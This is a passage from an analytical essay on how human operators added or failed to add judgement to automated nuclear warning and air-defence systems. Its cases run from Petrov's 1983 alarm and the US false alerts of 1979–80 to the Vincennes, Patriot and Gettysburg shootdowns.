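Petrov told both the BBC and the Associated Press that the odds were 50-50. In 2004 he said that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. By 50-50 he may only have meant that he didn't know. If he meant even odds literally, he must have found the alarm itself very convincing. Suppose, for illustration, that his reasons for doubt together cut the odds of an attack tenfold, to 1 to 1. The alarm alone would then have put the odds at 10 to 1, a 91 per cent chance of an attack.

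Because Petrov thought the odds were even, his report was also firmer than his belief. According to the Sun Journal, he firmly told his superiors that there was no attack. If he had reported only what he believed, he would have said that he couldn't tell. As with the battery commander's threshold, dismissing the alarm at even odds makes sense only if wrongly confirming an attack is worse than wrongly dismissing one. So the consequences of a mistake may have affected Petrov's decision even if he had no time to think about them.

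### What his superiors would have done

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote the 2000 article, published a correction to the popular story in 2022 on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account and thinks Petrov deserves praise for making the right call, but he doesn't believe the call prevented a nuclear war.

Podvig writes that once the computer had classified a signal as a launch, the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, especially if it showed more than one missile. At least three layers of assessment stood above Petrov's centre: the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Only those at the very top could decide to act. Podvig is certain that someone along the way would have recognised the alarm as false.

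Podvig also argues that the Soviet Union did not have a launch-on-warning posture, which would have meant firing its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. The United States had this posture, but he says Soviet geography ruled it out, whatever sensors the country built. Soviet planners expected to absorb a first strike and then retaliate with the missiles and submarines that survived. In the 1980s they were moving towards launch under attack, which meant firing the remaining missiles while others were being destroyed. This was possible because even a well-coordinated strike could not hit every target at once.

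Under either plan, the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil before retaliating. Until then, a warning could at most have led the General Staff, with the political leadership involved, to issue a preliminary command that readied the forces to retaliate but did not launch anything.

Two retired Russian generals support parts of this account. Vladimir Dvorkin told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for confirmation from the radars, a less demanding condition than waiting for explosions. Vasily Lata told the PIR Center that the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the control loop. If so, their alarms may not have gone to the General Staff automatically. In 2000 Forden, Podvig and Postol described automatic transmission only as a possibility, which they inferred from Petrov's recollection that the General Staff seemed to be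 calling him. Peace Magazine reports the automatic alert as fact but draws on Hoffman's interview with Petrov, so both sources may rest on Petrov's memory.

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and an expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if their officers had told them an attack was under way. Some evidence on timing supports him. Colonel General Ivan Yesin was responsible for medium-range missiles at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces in 1983. In an interview for Flashback Television's *1983 The Brink of Apocalypse*, he says that leaders in exercises needed at least three or four minutes to decide. His crews needed about three more to launch. With 30 minutes' warning, they could have fired before the American missiles landed.

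A launch was feasible, but that doesn't show that anyone planned one. Yesin also says that his regiments moved to field positions so that their missiles would survive until the leaders had decided, which fits Podvig's account better than Blair's. Blair (1997) describes a procedural deadline for responding to a suspected attack. Russian officers came within a few minutes of it in 1995, when they took about eight minutes to establish that an unidentified rocket was harmless. But this was more than eleven years after Petrov's alarm, and Podvig himself says that during the 1980s Soviet forces were preparing to respond faster.

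Podvig gives the better-supported description of Soviet plans. Blair's claim is about what frightened leaders would have done, and plans are weaker evidence of that. Podvig also concedes that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had stayed silent or confirmed the attack.

His certainty that someone higher up would have caught the error seems too strong for the first 15 minutes. Until the radars could have detected any missiles, the officers above Petrov had little to go on except the same satellite alarm, so the three layers of command were not three independent checks. Petrov's phone call may have been the only new information they received in those minutes.

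### Petrov as an adviser

Petrov was an adviser, meaning a person who adds information or judgement that someone else can use to decide. He gave his superiors his assessment of the alarm, whereas a relay in his place would only have passed the alarm on. He was neither a decider nor an actuator with respect to a nuclear launch, and had no power to order or forbid one.

The substitution test can be extended to advisers. An adviser turns the machine's output, m, and their own contribution, h, into a report, and the action depends on how other people use it. Petrov's knowledge clearly changed the report, but Podvig and Blair disagree about whether the report could have changed the action. If Podvig is right, no report from Serpukhov-15 could have caused a launch before the first explosions, though a mistaken one might have contributed to a preliminary command. If Blair is right, a mistaken report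 could have led to nuclear war.

Advisers are more useful when they pass on their reasons. By his own account, Petrov reported his conclusion that the system had malfunctioned. If he had also reported that he put the odds of a false alarm at even and distrusted the reliability rating, a general could have combined this with whatever else the General Staff had heard that night.

Suppose another officer had been on duty, with the same training about American strategy but no experience of the computer. He could have reported five launches at the highest reliability, added that five was a strangely small number, and passed on what the visual operators said. But he would have had no grounds for reporting a malfunction, because he would have taken the reliability rating as a reason to trust the warning. An officer who also lacked the training and had heard nothing from the operators could only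 have repeated what the automatic alarm had already sent.

Such an officer might still have said "false alarm" out of fear or hope, and he would have been right. His superiors would have heard the same words that Petrov used, but they would have learned nothing about the missiles, because he would have said the same during a real attack.

Petrov thought his colleagues would have confirmed the alarm. He told the BBC that they were professional soldiers, taught to give and obey orders, and that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. Chatham House reports that Petrov was on shift only because a colleague was ill. It adds that Blair, who had met Petrov, also thought he had not been conditioned to accept a computer's assessment as final. Neither Petrov nor Blair could know what the sick colleague would have reported.

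## Did American warning staff act on what they knew in 1960, 1979 and 1980?

The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 left better evidence than Petrov's did, because officials wrote memos about them within days. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reproduces many of these memos. According to the memos, officers often realised within minutes that an alarm was probably false, but their doubts affected what happened next less than one might expect.

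### The moon over Thule

In 1960 a powerful new radar at Thule, Greenland, scanned for Soviet missiles coming over the North Pole. It was part of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which sent warnings to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command in Colorado. On 5 October the radar picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 per cent. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, bombers stood ready on their runways while air bases waited for red alerts.

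The best-documented reason to doubt the alarm was on the display itself. More than a hundred objects seemed to be crossing the pole, but the computers showed no point of origin and predicted no impact points, according to a Time piece about a television re-creation of that night. NORAD's commander concluded that it was not an attack.

The more famous reason is that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting. In a popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of NORAD asks an intelligence officer where Khrushchev is. Khrushchev's presence in New York is documented, but the evidence that it influenced anyone's decision is much weaker, since it comes from anecdotes like this one.

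Only Khrushchev's whereabouts would count as independent information. The missing impact points were part of the machine's output, so engineers could have programmed a relay to reject any attack warning that lacked them. Khrushchev's visit was political context that made a Soviet attack less likely that week. But the visit was widely reported, and an officer who had already allowed for it that morning could not count it again when the alarm came.

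### An exercise on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack that was really a test scenario. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered the live warning computers by accident. How the data got there is unclear, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

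Unlike the moon echoes, the simulated attack looked convincing. In a memo to President Jimmy Carter, included in Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained how officers recognised it as false. Some sensors sent data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Officers at both places noticed anomalies within a minute. NORAD staff began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. Their screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches.

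Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then, ten fighters and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had taken off, but the president was not aboard.

The doubts also took time to reach the White House. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, recounts that William Odom, a military aide, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Odom called a third time, one minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates's account is second-hand, from Brzezinski. NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought almost from the start that the alarm was very probably false. If both accounts are right, an adviser who might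 have urged retaliation spent several minutes without knowing that the warning staff doubted the alarm.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that bomber crews went to their planes, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear forces. The memo was written closer to the event, though Brown had a reason to reassure the president.

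### Which command posts saw the sensors

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the next set of alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that four command posts assessed warnings. All four received data directly from the infrared satellites and from the PAVE PAWS radars, which watch for missiles launched from submarines. Data from the other sensors, including BMEWS, went only to NORAD, which analysed it and sent the results to the other three posts.

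| Command post | Direct sensor data | False counts on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, Colorado | All sensors | None on its own screens |
| SAC, Nebraska | Satellites and PAVE PAWS | 2, then 200, then 2,020 |
| National Military Command Center, the Pentagon | Satellites and PAVE PAWS | 200, then 220 |
| Alternate command center, Maryland | Satellites and PAVE PAWS | None reported |

An officer at SAC could therefore check a warning of a submarine attack against both the sensor data and NORAD's count. For intercontinental missiles launched from Soviet territory, the officer could see whether the satellites had detected a launch but depended on NORAD for the radar tracks.

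When data were ambiguous, the four posts held a telephone conference. The lowest tier was the Missile Display Conference, in which duty officers compared what they saw. They held more than four of these a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980, and only 147 of them concerned possible threats to North America. The next tier, the Threat Assessment Conference, brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to help forces survive an attack. The highest tier, the Missile Attack Conference, would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

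One of the rare Threat Assessment Conferences concerned real missiles. On the night of 14 March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands produced a track whose possible impact points included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the conference ended after five minutes, once the staff knew that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had its own procedures and did not wait for the other posts to agree, and Odom noted that it had changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began.

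### Thirty-two minutes on 3 June

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and Brown puts the number at 200. Hart and Goldwater write that SAC staff telephoned NORAD, where officers had no sign of a launch.

About two minutes after the first display, SAC's duty controller ordered all alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines. If the phone call came first, the controller had already heard from the best-informed command post that nothing was coming. But Pavel Podvig points out in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that no other official account mentions the call.

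Podvig reconstructs the next half-hour partly from a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, whose surviving copy is hard to read in places. NORAD reported "all clear" about a minute after the order. SAC's display went blank, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Six minutes into the incident, the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS.

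Twelve minutes in, the Pentagon's display began to show 200 missiles, and the duty officer there called a Missile Display Conference. Soon the display showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all supposedly landed already. NORAD judged the information false about a minute after the conference began.

The incident could have ended there, but about nine minutes later the Pentagon duty officer upgraded the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. That set off further precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. NORAD then gave a formal "no". The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC ended its alert a minute later. The Pacific aircraft stayed in the air for several hours.

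Air Force staff told Senate investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different things. An officer at one post could notice the first two signs without help, but noticing the third required officers at different posts to tell each other what was on their screens.

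Nobody believed the alarm, but the duty officer still called a more serious conference. According to Hart and Goldwater, the officer did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation "way too generous", since NORAD had already rejected the alarm more than once. Both may be right. The officer may sincerely have wanted to close the matter and had no accepted way to do so except by escalating, which led to an aircraft taking off.

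In Podvig's account, the president's airborne command post near Washington taxied into position but did not take off, because a senior watch officer told its crew to hold when the submarine threat disappeared from the display. Podvig suspects that a different watch officer was responsible for the Pacific aircraft. The two cases are hard to compare directly because the Pacific aircraft took off much later and in response to the conference. Still, they suggest that some officers in the chain had more freedom than others, or used it differently.

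### Twos where the zeros should have been

The cause was a faulty chip in a communications device at NORAD. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, so a test message could show 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

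NORAD's own screens received their data by another route. Brown told Carter in his memo of 7 June, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that no false data ever appeared on them. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the others, so its staff, who knew there was no attack, could not see what was alarming SAC. SAC's staff could see the false numbers but had a less complete view of the sensors.

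NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that NORAD had learned something from November 1979. That may be so, but NORAD's staff had much less to react to, because this time the false attack appeared on other people's screens instead of theirs.

Unlike the second screens in the earlier examples, the direct sensor data added independent information on 3 June, because it bypassed the fault between the sensors and the count. RAND notes that requiring satellites and radars to confirm each other does not prevent false alarms that arise outside both systems, as this one did. The officers needed to compare the count with the sensor data it was supposed to summarise.

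Every count reported on 3 June consisted only of twos and zeros, but there is no sign that anyone used this clue that night. An officer who knew about the test message and its zeros might have recognised the pattern, in the way that Petrov's knowledge of his computer made him suspicious of its reliability rating. Podvig points out, however, that random twos don't account for readings of 9,000 missiles at the alternate command center on 28 May and six missiles at the Pentagon on 6 June.

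### The same alarm three days later

After 3 June, NORAD's technicians added a software check to catch the error and returned the computers to that night's configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. The false numbers came back on the afternoon of 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and within seconds the alternate command center's showed 2,020 and the Pentagon's showed six.

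After the first alarm, the Pentagon had given the command centres a permanently open voice line so that staff could override false computer warnings faster, according to a summary attached to Brzezinski, *Missile Warning Incident*. SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft to start engines. At about the same time, two minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon called a Missile Display Conference. NORAD formally rejected the warning about a minute and a half later, and the conference ended soon afterwards. SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes, until after the last false numbers had disappeared.

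It is hard to see why SAC needed those 13 minutes, though the first two are easier to defend. Hart and Goldwater do not say whether anyone had told SAC that NORAD was running the faulty configuration on purpose. The software check may even have made the second alarm more convincing. If SAC's staff believed the check would catch false counts, a count that got past it would have seemed more likely to be real. This is only a possibility, but it shows how a partial repair can make an operator's knowledge of an old fault less useful.

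The official accounts also disagree about basic facts:

- **Length.** Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, told the secretary of state that each June alarm lasted about three minutes. Brown's memo gives 32 minutes for the first conference to end and 17 for SAC to end its second alert. Bartholomew may have counted only the first few minutes, before SAC's engines stopped.
- **Seriousness.** GAO lists a Threat Assessment Conference on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, puts the incident below that level, and Hart and Goldwater's list of such conferences leaves it out.
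- **Cause.** Hart and Goldwater treat 6 June as a successful attempt to reproduce the fault. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again under tests. Perhaps only the later attempts failed.

None of these disagreements affects the central fact that SAC started engines on both days while the sensors showed no attack.

### Checklists against judgement

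Podvig argues that the operators had access to data showing no attack but still gave great weight to a display of random numbers because their checklists specified a response to it. He thinks neither Missile Display Conference in June should have taken place, and he sees no reasonable explanation for the Threat Assessment Conference. He suggests that a checklist option for distrusting the machine might have helped. The staff had none and apparently did not feel free to invent one. He also thinks the procedures rested on an assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and that this assumption shaped the officers' judgement as well as their checklists.

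The official defence is that starting engines was a small, reversible step. Submarine missiles could arrive within minutes and destroy any bombers still on the ground. Hart and Goldwater call the order prudent and stress that it did not lead automatically to an attack, which would have required many more steps under senior civilian and military control. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, likewise defended SAC's alerts as precautions for survival. Bartholomew compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in decisions to retaliate.

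The threshold from the earlier battery example, F / (F + M), makes this defence more precise. Here F is the harm from starting the engines for nothing, and M is the harm from leaving the bombers on the ground during a real attack. If M is 10,000 times F, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the controller should start the engines when the chance of an attack is above about one in 10,000. An officer who is 99.9 per cent sure that the alarm is false still sees a one in 1,000 chance of an attack, and so should give the order.

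So an officer could understand the evidence, conclude that the alarm was almost certainly false, and still be right to take the action the display seemed to require. This weakens Podvig's argument about the first two minutes of 3 June, because starting engines does not show that SAC's staff believed the numbers.

It does less to justify sending the crews out on 6 June. By then the officers had sensors that showed no attack, a known fault that had produced very similar numbers three days before, and an open line to NORAD. Together these could have lowered the estimated chance of an attack below one in 10,000, particularly once NORAD had rejected the alarm. A controller free to act on that knowledge could have kept the crews in their barracks, or at least sent them back 13 minutes earlier.

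F may also be larger than fuel and lost sleep. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead staff to ignore a real one. Journalists asked what would happen if Soviet officers saw the American alert and responded with their own, and a defence official would not rule out a chain reaction. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that similar alarms could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. In 1985 GAO told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". This was harsher than Hart and Goldwater's verdict that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war, but both can be true because a premature reaction need not be a nuclear launch.

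There is also a case for checklists, which Hart and Goldwater thought would be very useful in a real attack, when staff would be under great pressure. They also noticed confusion at the command posts after the officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the staff could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. An officer who has just dismissed a false report of 2,020 missiles might be too quick to dismiss a real report soon afterwards. But the senators doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation, and left open how much to leave to judgement.

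The strongest evidence about SAC's duty controller is a change in the controller's instructions that Hart and Goldwater mention briefly. Before June 1980, the controller was instructed to alert the bomber and tanker crews "upon any indication" of missile attack. On paper, this gave the controller authority to have the engines started but no discretion to leave them off. Brown confirmed to Carter that SAC took these steps even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

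For that order, the controller was an actuator. He had independent information, and by all accounts he and his colleagues understood it, but the instructions prescribed the same action whatever the sensors showed. A relay connected to NORAD's count would also have sent the crews to their aircraft, though it might have needed a short delay to ignore alarms like the one on 28 May, when the same fault put 2,020 missiles on SAC's display for six seconds and the alarm vanished before anyone acted. People higher up had more room to decide. No bombers taxied or took off on either day, and NORAD's assessments helped to end the conferences.

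If Brown's account is correct, SAC's officers had the same kind of sensor data during the November 1979 alarm but did not alert the bombers. Either their instructions were different or they felt able to depart from them, and the released documents do not show which.

After the June alarms the military changed the procedure. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), an internal memo, records a conference call on 13 June to make sure that every command understood the new rules, but their content is still withheld in the copy released in 2025. According to NORAD's talking paper, under the new rules SAC would not raise its posture until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data had arrived. Hart and Goldwater add that the duty officer now had to compare the sensor data with NORAD's count "under most conditions".

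Under the new rule, the engines could stay off if a sensor display was blank. Whether this made the duty officer a decider depends on how much judgement the rule left in comparing the displays. If it prescribed a response to every combination, a relay with two inputs could have done the same job.

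## Why have air-defence crews fired on friendly and civilian aircraft?

Air-defence crews often have less time to decide than staff at a nuclear warning post, who can question an alarm for several minutes and still cancel most of the precautions they have ordered. Crews also cannot undo a missile strike on an aircraft.

Crews rely heavily on IFF (identification friend or foe). A ship or missile battery sends a radio challenge, and equipment on the aircraft replies with a code. Civil and military aircraft both send Mode 3 replies, while only military aircraft use Mode 2. Modes 4 and 5 are encrypted, so only friendly forces can answer. A valid Mode 4 or 5 reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because airliners and friendly jets with broken IFF equipment can't send one either.

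### The airliner that seemed to dive

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. Vincennes had Aegis, a system of radars and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles towards them. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

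According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, recordings of the Aegis sensor data show an airliner climbing steadily on a nearly constant heading and sending a civil Mode 3 code throughout. Data from a nearby frigate, USS Sides, match these recordings. But Rogers's crew told him that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

The Pentagon's first public account contained similar errors. In *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Los Angeles Times compared it with the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described a plane flying outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles per hour and diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Fogarty found that the plane was inside the corridor at 10,000 feet, climbing, and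 flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour.

The crew also had information that did not come from the radar, and they got that wrong too. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that they linked the airliner to a military Mode 2 signal from a plane on the ground. An officer had a sailor check the published flight schedule, and the sailor found no flight due. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 was late. (Later accounts put the take-off at either 9:47 or 10:17, probably because they use different clocks.)

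In the earlier invented example, an operator who knew the flight schedules vetoed all 20 wrongful shots. The Vincennes had the schedule on board, but because of the sailor's mistake it counted as evidence against the aircraft being an airliner. Someone did suggest that the aircraft was commercial, but according to the Iran Chamber Society, Rogers acknowledged this warning and essentially ignored it.

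Rogers had little time to resolve any of this. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* that the crew dealt with both the gunboats and the unknown aircraft for 3 minutes and 45 seconds after the aircraft took off, while hearing what sounded like bullets hitting the hull. One of the ship's guns jammed, and Rogers ordered a turn so sharp that loose objects flew across the command centre.

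Crowe thought Rogers had acted reasonably. In the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he argued that Rogers had to assume the aircraft was part of the battle until someone proved otherwise, and "the proof never came". By this reasoning, the crew's inability to identify the aircraft counted as a reason to fire.

The mistakes began before the reports reached Rogers. He was told that a fighter was descending towards his ship, which was already under fire, so his decision is easier to defend than the reports. The inquiry also faulted an officer for passing on information without verifying it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Pentagon leaders then withdrew the officer's censure, according to a covering memo to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing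 of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

The USS Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a person's own information makes a machine safer. The ship's Aegis system supplied the aircraft's track, but people had to decide what kind of track justified firing a missile. Captain Rogers was a decider, and what his crew added to the data made the outcome worse. An automatic system set to fire only on descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, but one set to fire on any unidentified aircraft approaching the ship would also have shot it down. Whether automation would have done better therefore depends on the rule it was given.

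### A Tornado labelled as a missile

Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each engagement, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, airliners and decoys make classification much harder. Crews were initially told not to use automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after using Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

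On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery guarding a base in Kuwait shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning there, killing both crew members. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports the American finding that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and that the battery had fired in self-defence.

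Two faults together led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British Board of Inquiry found that the jet's Mode 4 IFF was not working and that its crew didn't know (summarised in Gadsden and Outteridge, 2006). A Mode 4 reply would have stopped Patriot from treating the jet as a threat. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were also so generic that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them.

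The battery's crew might have doubted the label because, according to Shukla, nobody expected an anti-radiation missile attack in that area. As with the invented missile alarm, the rarity of the threat was a reason for doubt that did not come from the machine.

The crew could not easily check the system's label because they lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture. Shukla also thinks that a deliberate pause could have given the system time to correct its label, or other units time to identify the aircraft. But a pause is dangerous if the missile is real, since it would be heading for the crew's own radar. The Board found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and engage early.

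Hawley also criticises how the Army staffed and trained Patriot units after 1991. It gave them less experienced crews and less training, and taught the crews to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and a crew that completed them counted as ready. Hawley concludes that a system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Under the substitution test, such training can turn an operator whose job is to be a decider into an actuator.

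Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation. But the Army's own board also criticised the rote drills, and one of its technical specialists told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to give people a chance to check each target again before firing. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, an unusual arrangement in which nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

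Electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. Hawley explains that the tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18.

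The director had full control over whether anything launched, but he either didn't know or had forgotten that his order would have the same effect as pressing a fire button. He did not intend to fire, and he could have waited if he had known the batteries' mode.

The Army's board recommended reprimanding him because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Hawley may be right about the reprimand, but the two positions are compatible, because evidence can be on a screen and still be hard to notice in the seconds before impact.

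By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. After the second, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

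### A radar pointing the wrong way

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's final accident report, published in March 2021, attributes the shootdown to a chain of errors. The crew had not realigned the radar with north after the unit moved, so its bearings were wrong by about 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from Tehran, but to the operator it seemed to be approaching the city.

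The operator tried to report the track to his command centre, but the message did not get through. According to the Iranian report, his instructions were to hold fire if he got no answer, and he fired anyway. If he trusted the alignment, he could not have learned the aircraft's true direction from the display, however carefully he read it. But a relay that closed only on permission from above would not have fired. In Iran's account the rule required restraint, whereas the rule for the American bomber controller in 1980 required him to act whatever he knew.

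Much of this account relies on Iran's own statements. A Canadian government team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a planned attack on the airliner, but it criticised Iran for giving too little evidence for its explanation. The team held senior officials responsible as well as the operator, partly because the officials had left the airspace open to civil flights.

### What people around Gettysburg knew

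The downing of an American jet in the Red Sea in December 2024 is the clearest case of information that existed but did not reach the person who needed it. The carrier USS Harry S. Truman and her escorts had just carried out their first strike on the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles. USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, commanded the group's air and missile defence. Shortly before 11:30 p.m. GMT on 21 December, Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18F jets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both.

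The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second jet's crew used afterburners to escape, and the missile fired at them missed by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy published its investigation a year later, with many passages blacked out.

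Almost every system that could have identified the jets had some problem.

| System | What it normally contributes | Condition before the shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 5 IFF | Encrypted replies from friendly aircraft | About eleven failures a day in the previous week, and five in the last five hours |
| Link 16 | A data network on which friendly units report who and where they are | Frequent losses, including one of about three hours that evening |
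| Cooperative Engagement Capability | A shared picture from the radars of several ships and aircraft | Known faults from the start of the deployment |
| Gettysburg's own radar | Continuous tracking of aircraft nearby | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed |
| E-2D Hawkeye | A radar aircraft's view from above | A radar malfunction |

The IFF figures come from Shukla, who also reports that nobody told the carrier about the last five failures. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shooting, so the outage alone can't explain the mistake. But TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators' finding that the link was still performing badly in the hours before the engagement.

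The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the broken IFF or with the $55 million the Navy has since spent on fixing Aegis. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) doesn't mention equipment in its short summary of the case. It blames poor joint training and a lack of both cohesion in the group and "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up firmly enough.

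Some of the crew knew about the faulty IFF. But a new watch took over in the ship's command centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators didn't know about the fault, so two aircraft that didn't answer looked like a threat to them.

Their ignorance of the fault mattered because the fault made a missing IFF reply much weaker evidence that a track was hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten approaching tracks is a hostile missile, which never answers IFF, and the rest are friendly aircraft. If the equipment misses 1 per cent of friendly replies, a silent track has a 92 per cent chance of being hostile. If it misses 30 per cent, the chance is only 27 per cent. An officer who has not heard about the fault will therefore greatly overestimate the chance that a silent track is hostile.

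Gettysburg's crew also didn't know where their own aircraft were supposed to be. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the group, and her officers had taken no part in planning the strike. Shukla reports that they had a few printed slides, which did not include the plan for the defending fighters. Observers on board believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The captain had some reason to doubt this, because he knew that the flying plan had changed. He had been surprised when the carrier reassigned strike jets to air defence that evening, and had telephoned his superiors to object.

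People on the carrier knew more than the cruiser's crew. Shukla writes that the first jet had checked in with the carrier's approach control and had descended to 2,000 feet. At about the time of the first shot, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what the cruiser's crew had called a missile. Someone then called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit.

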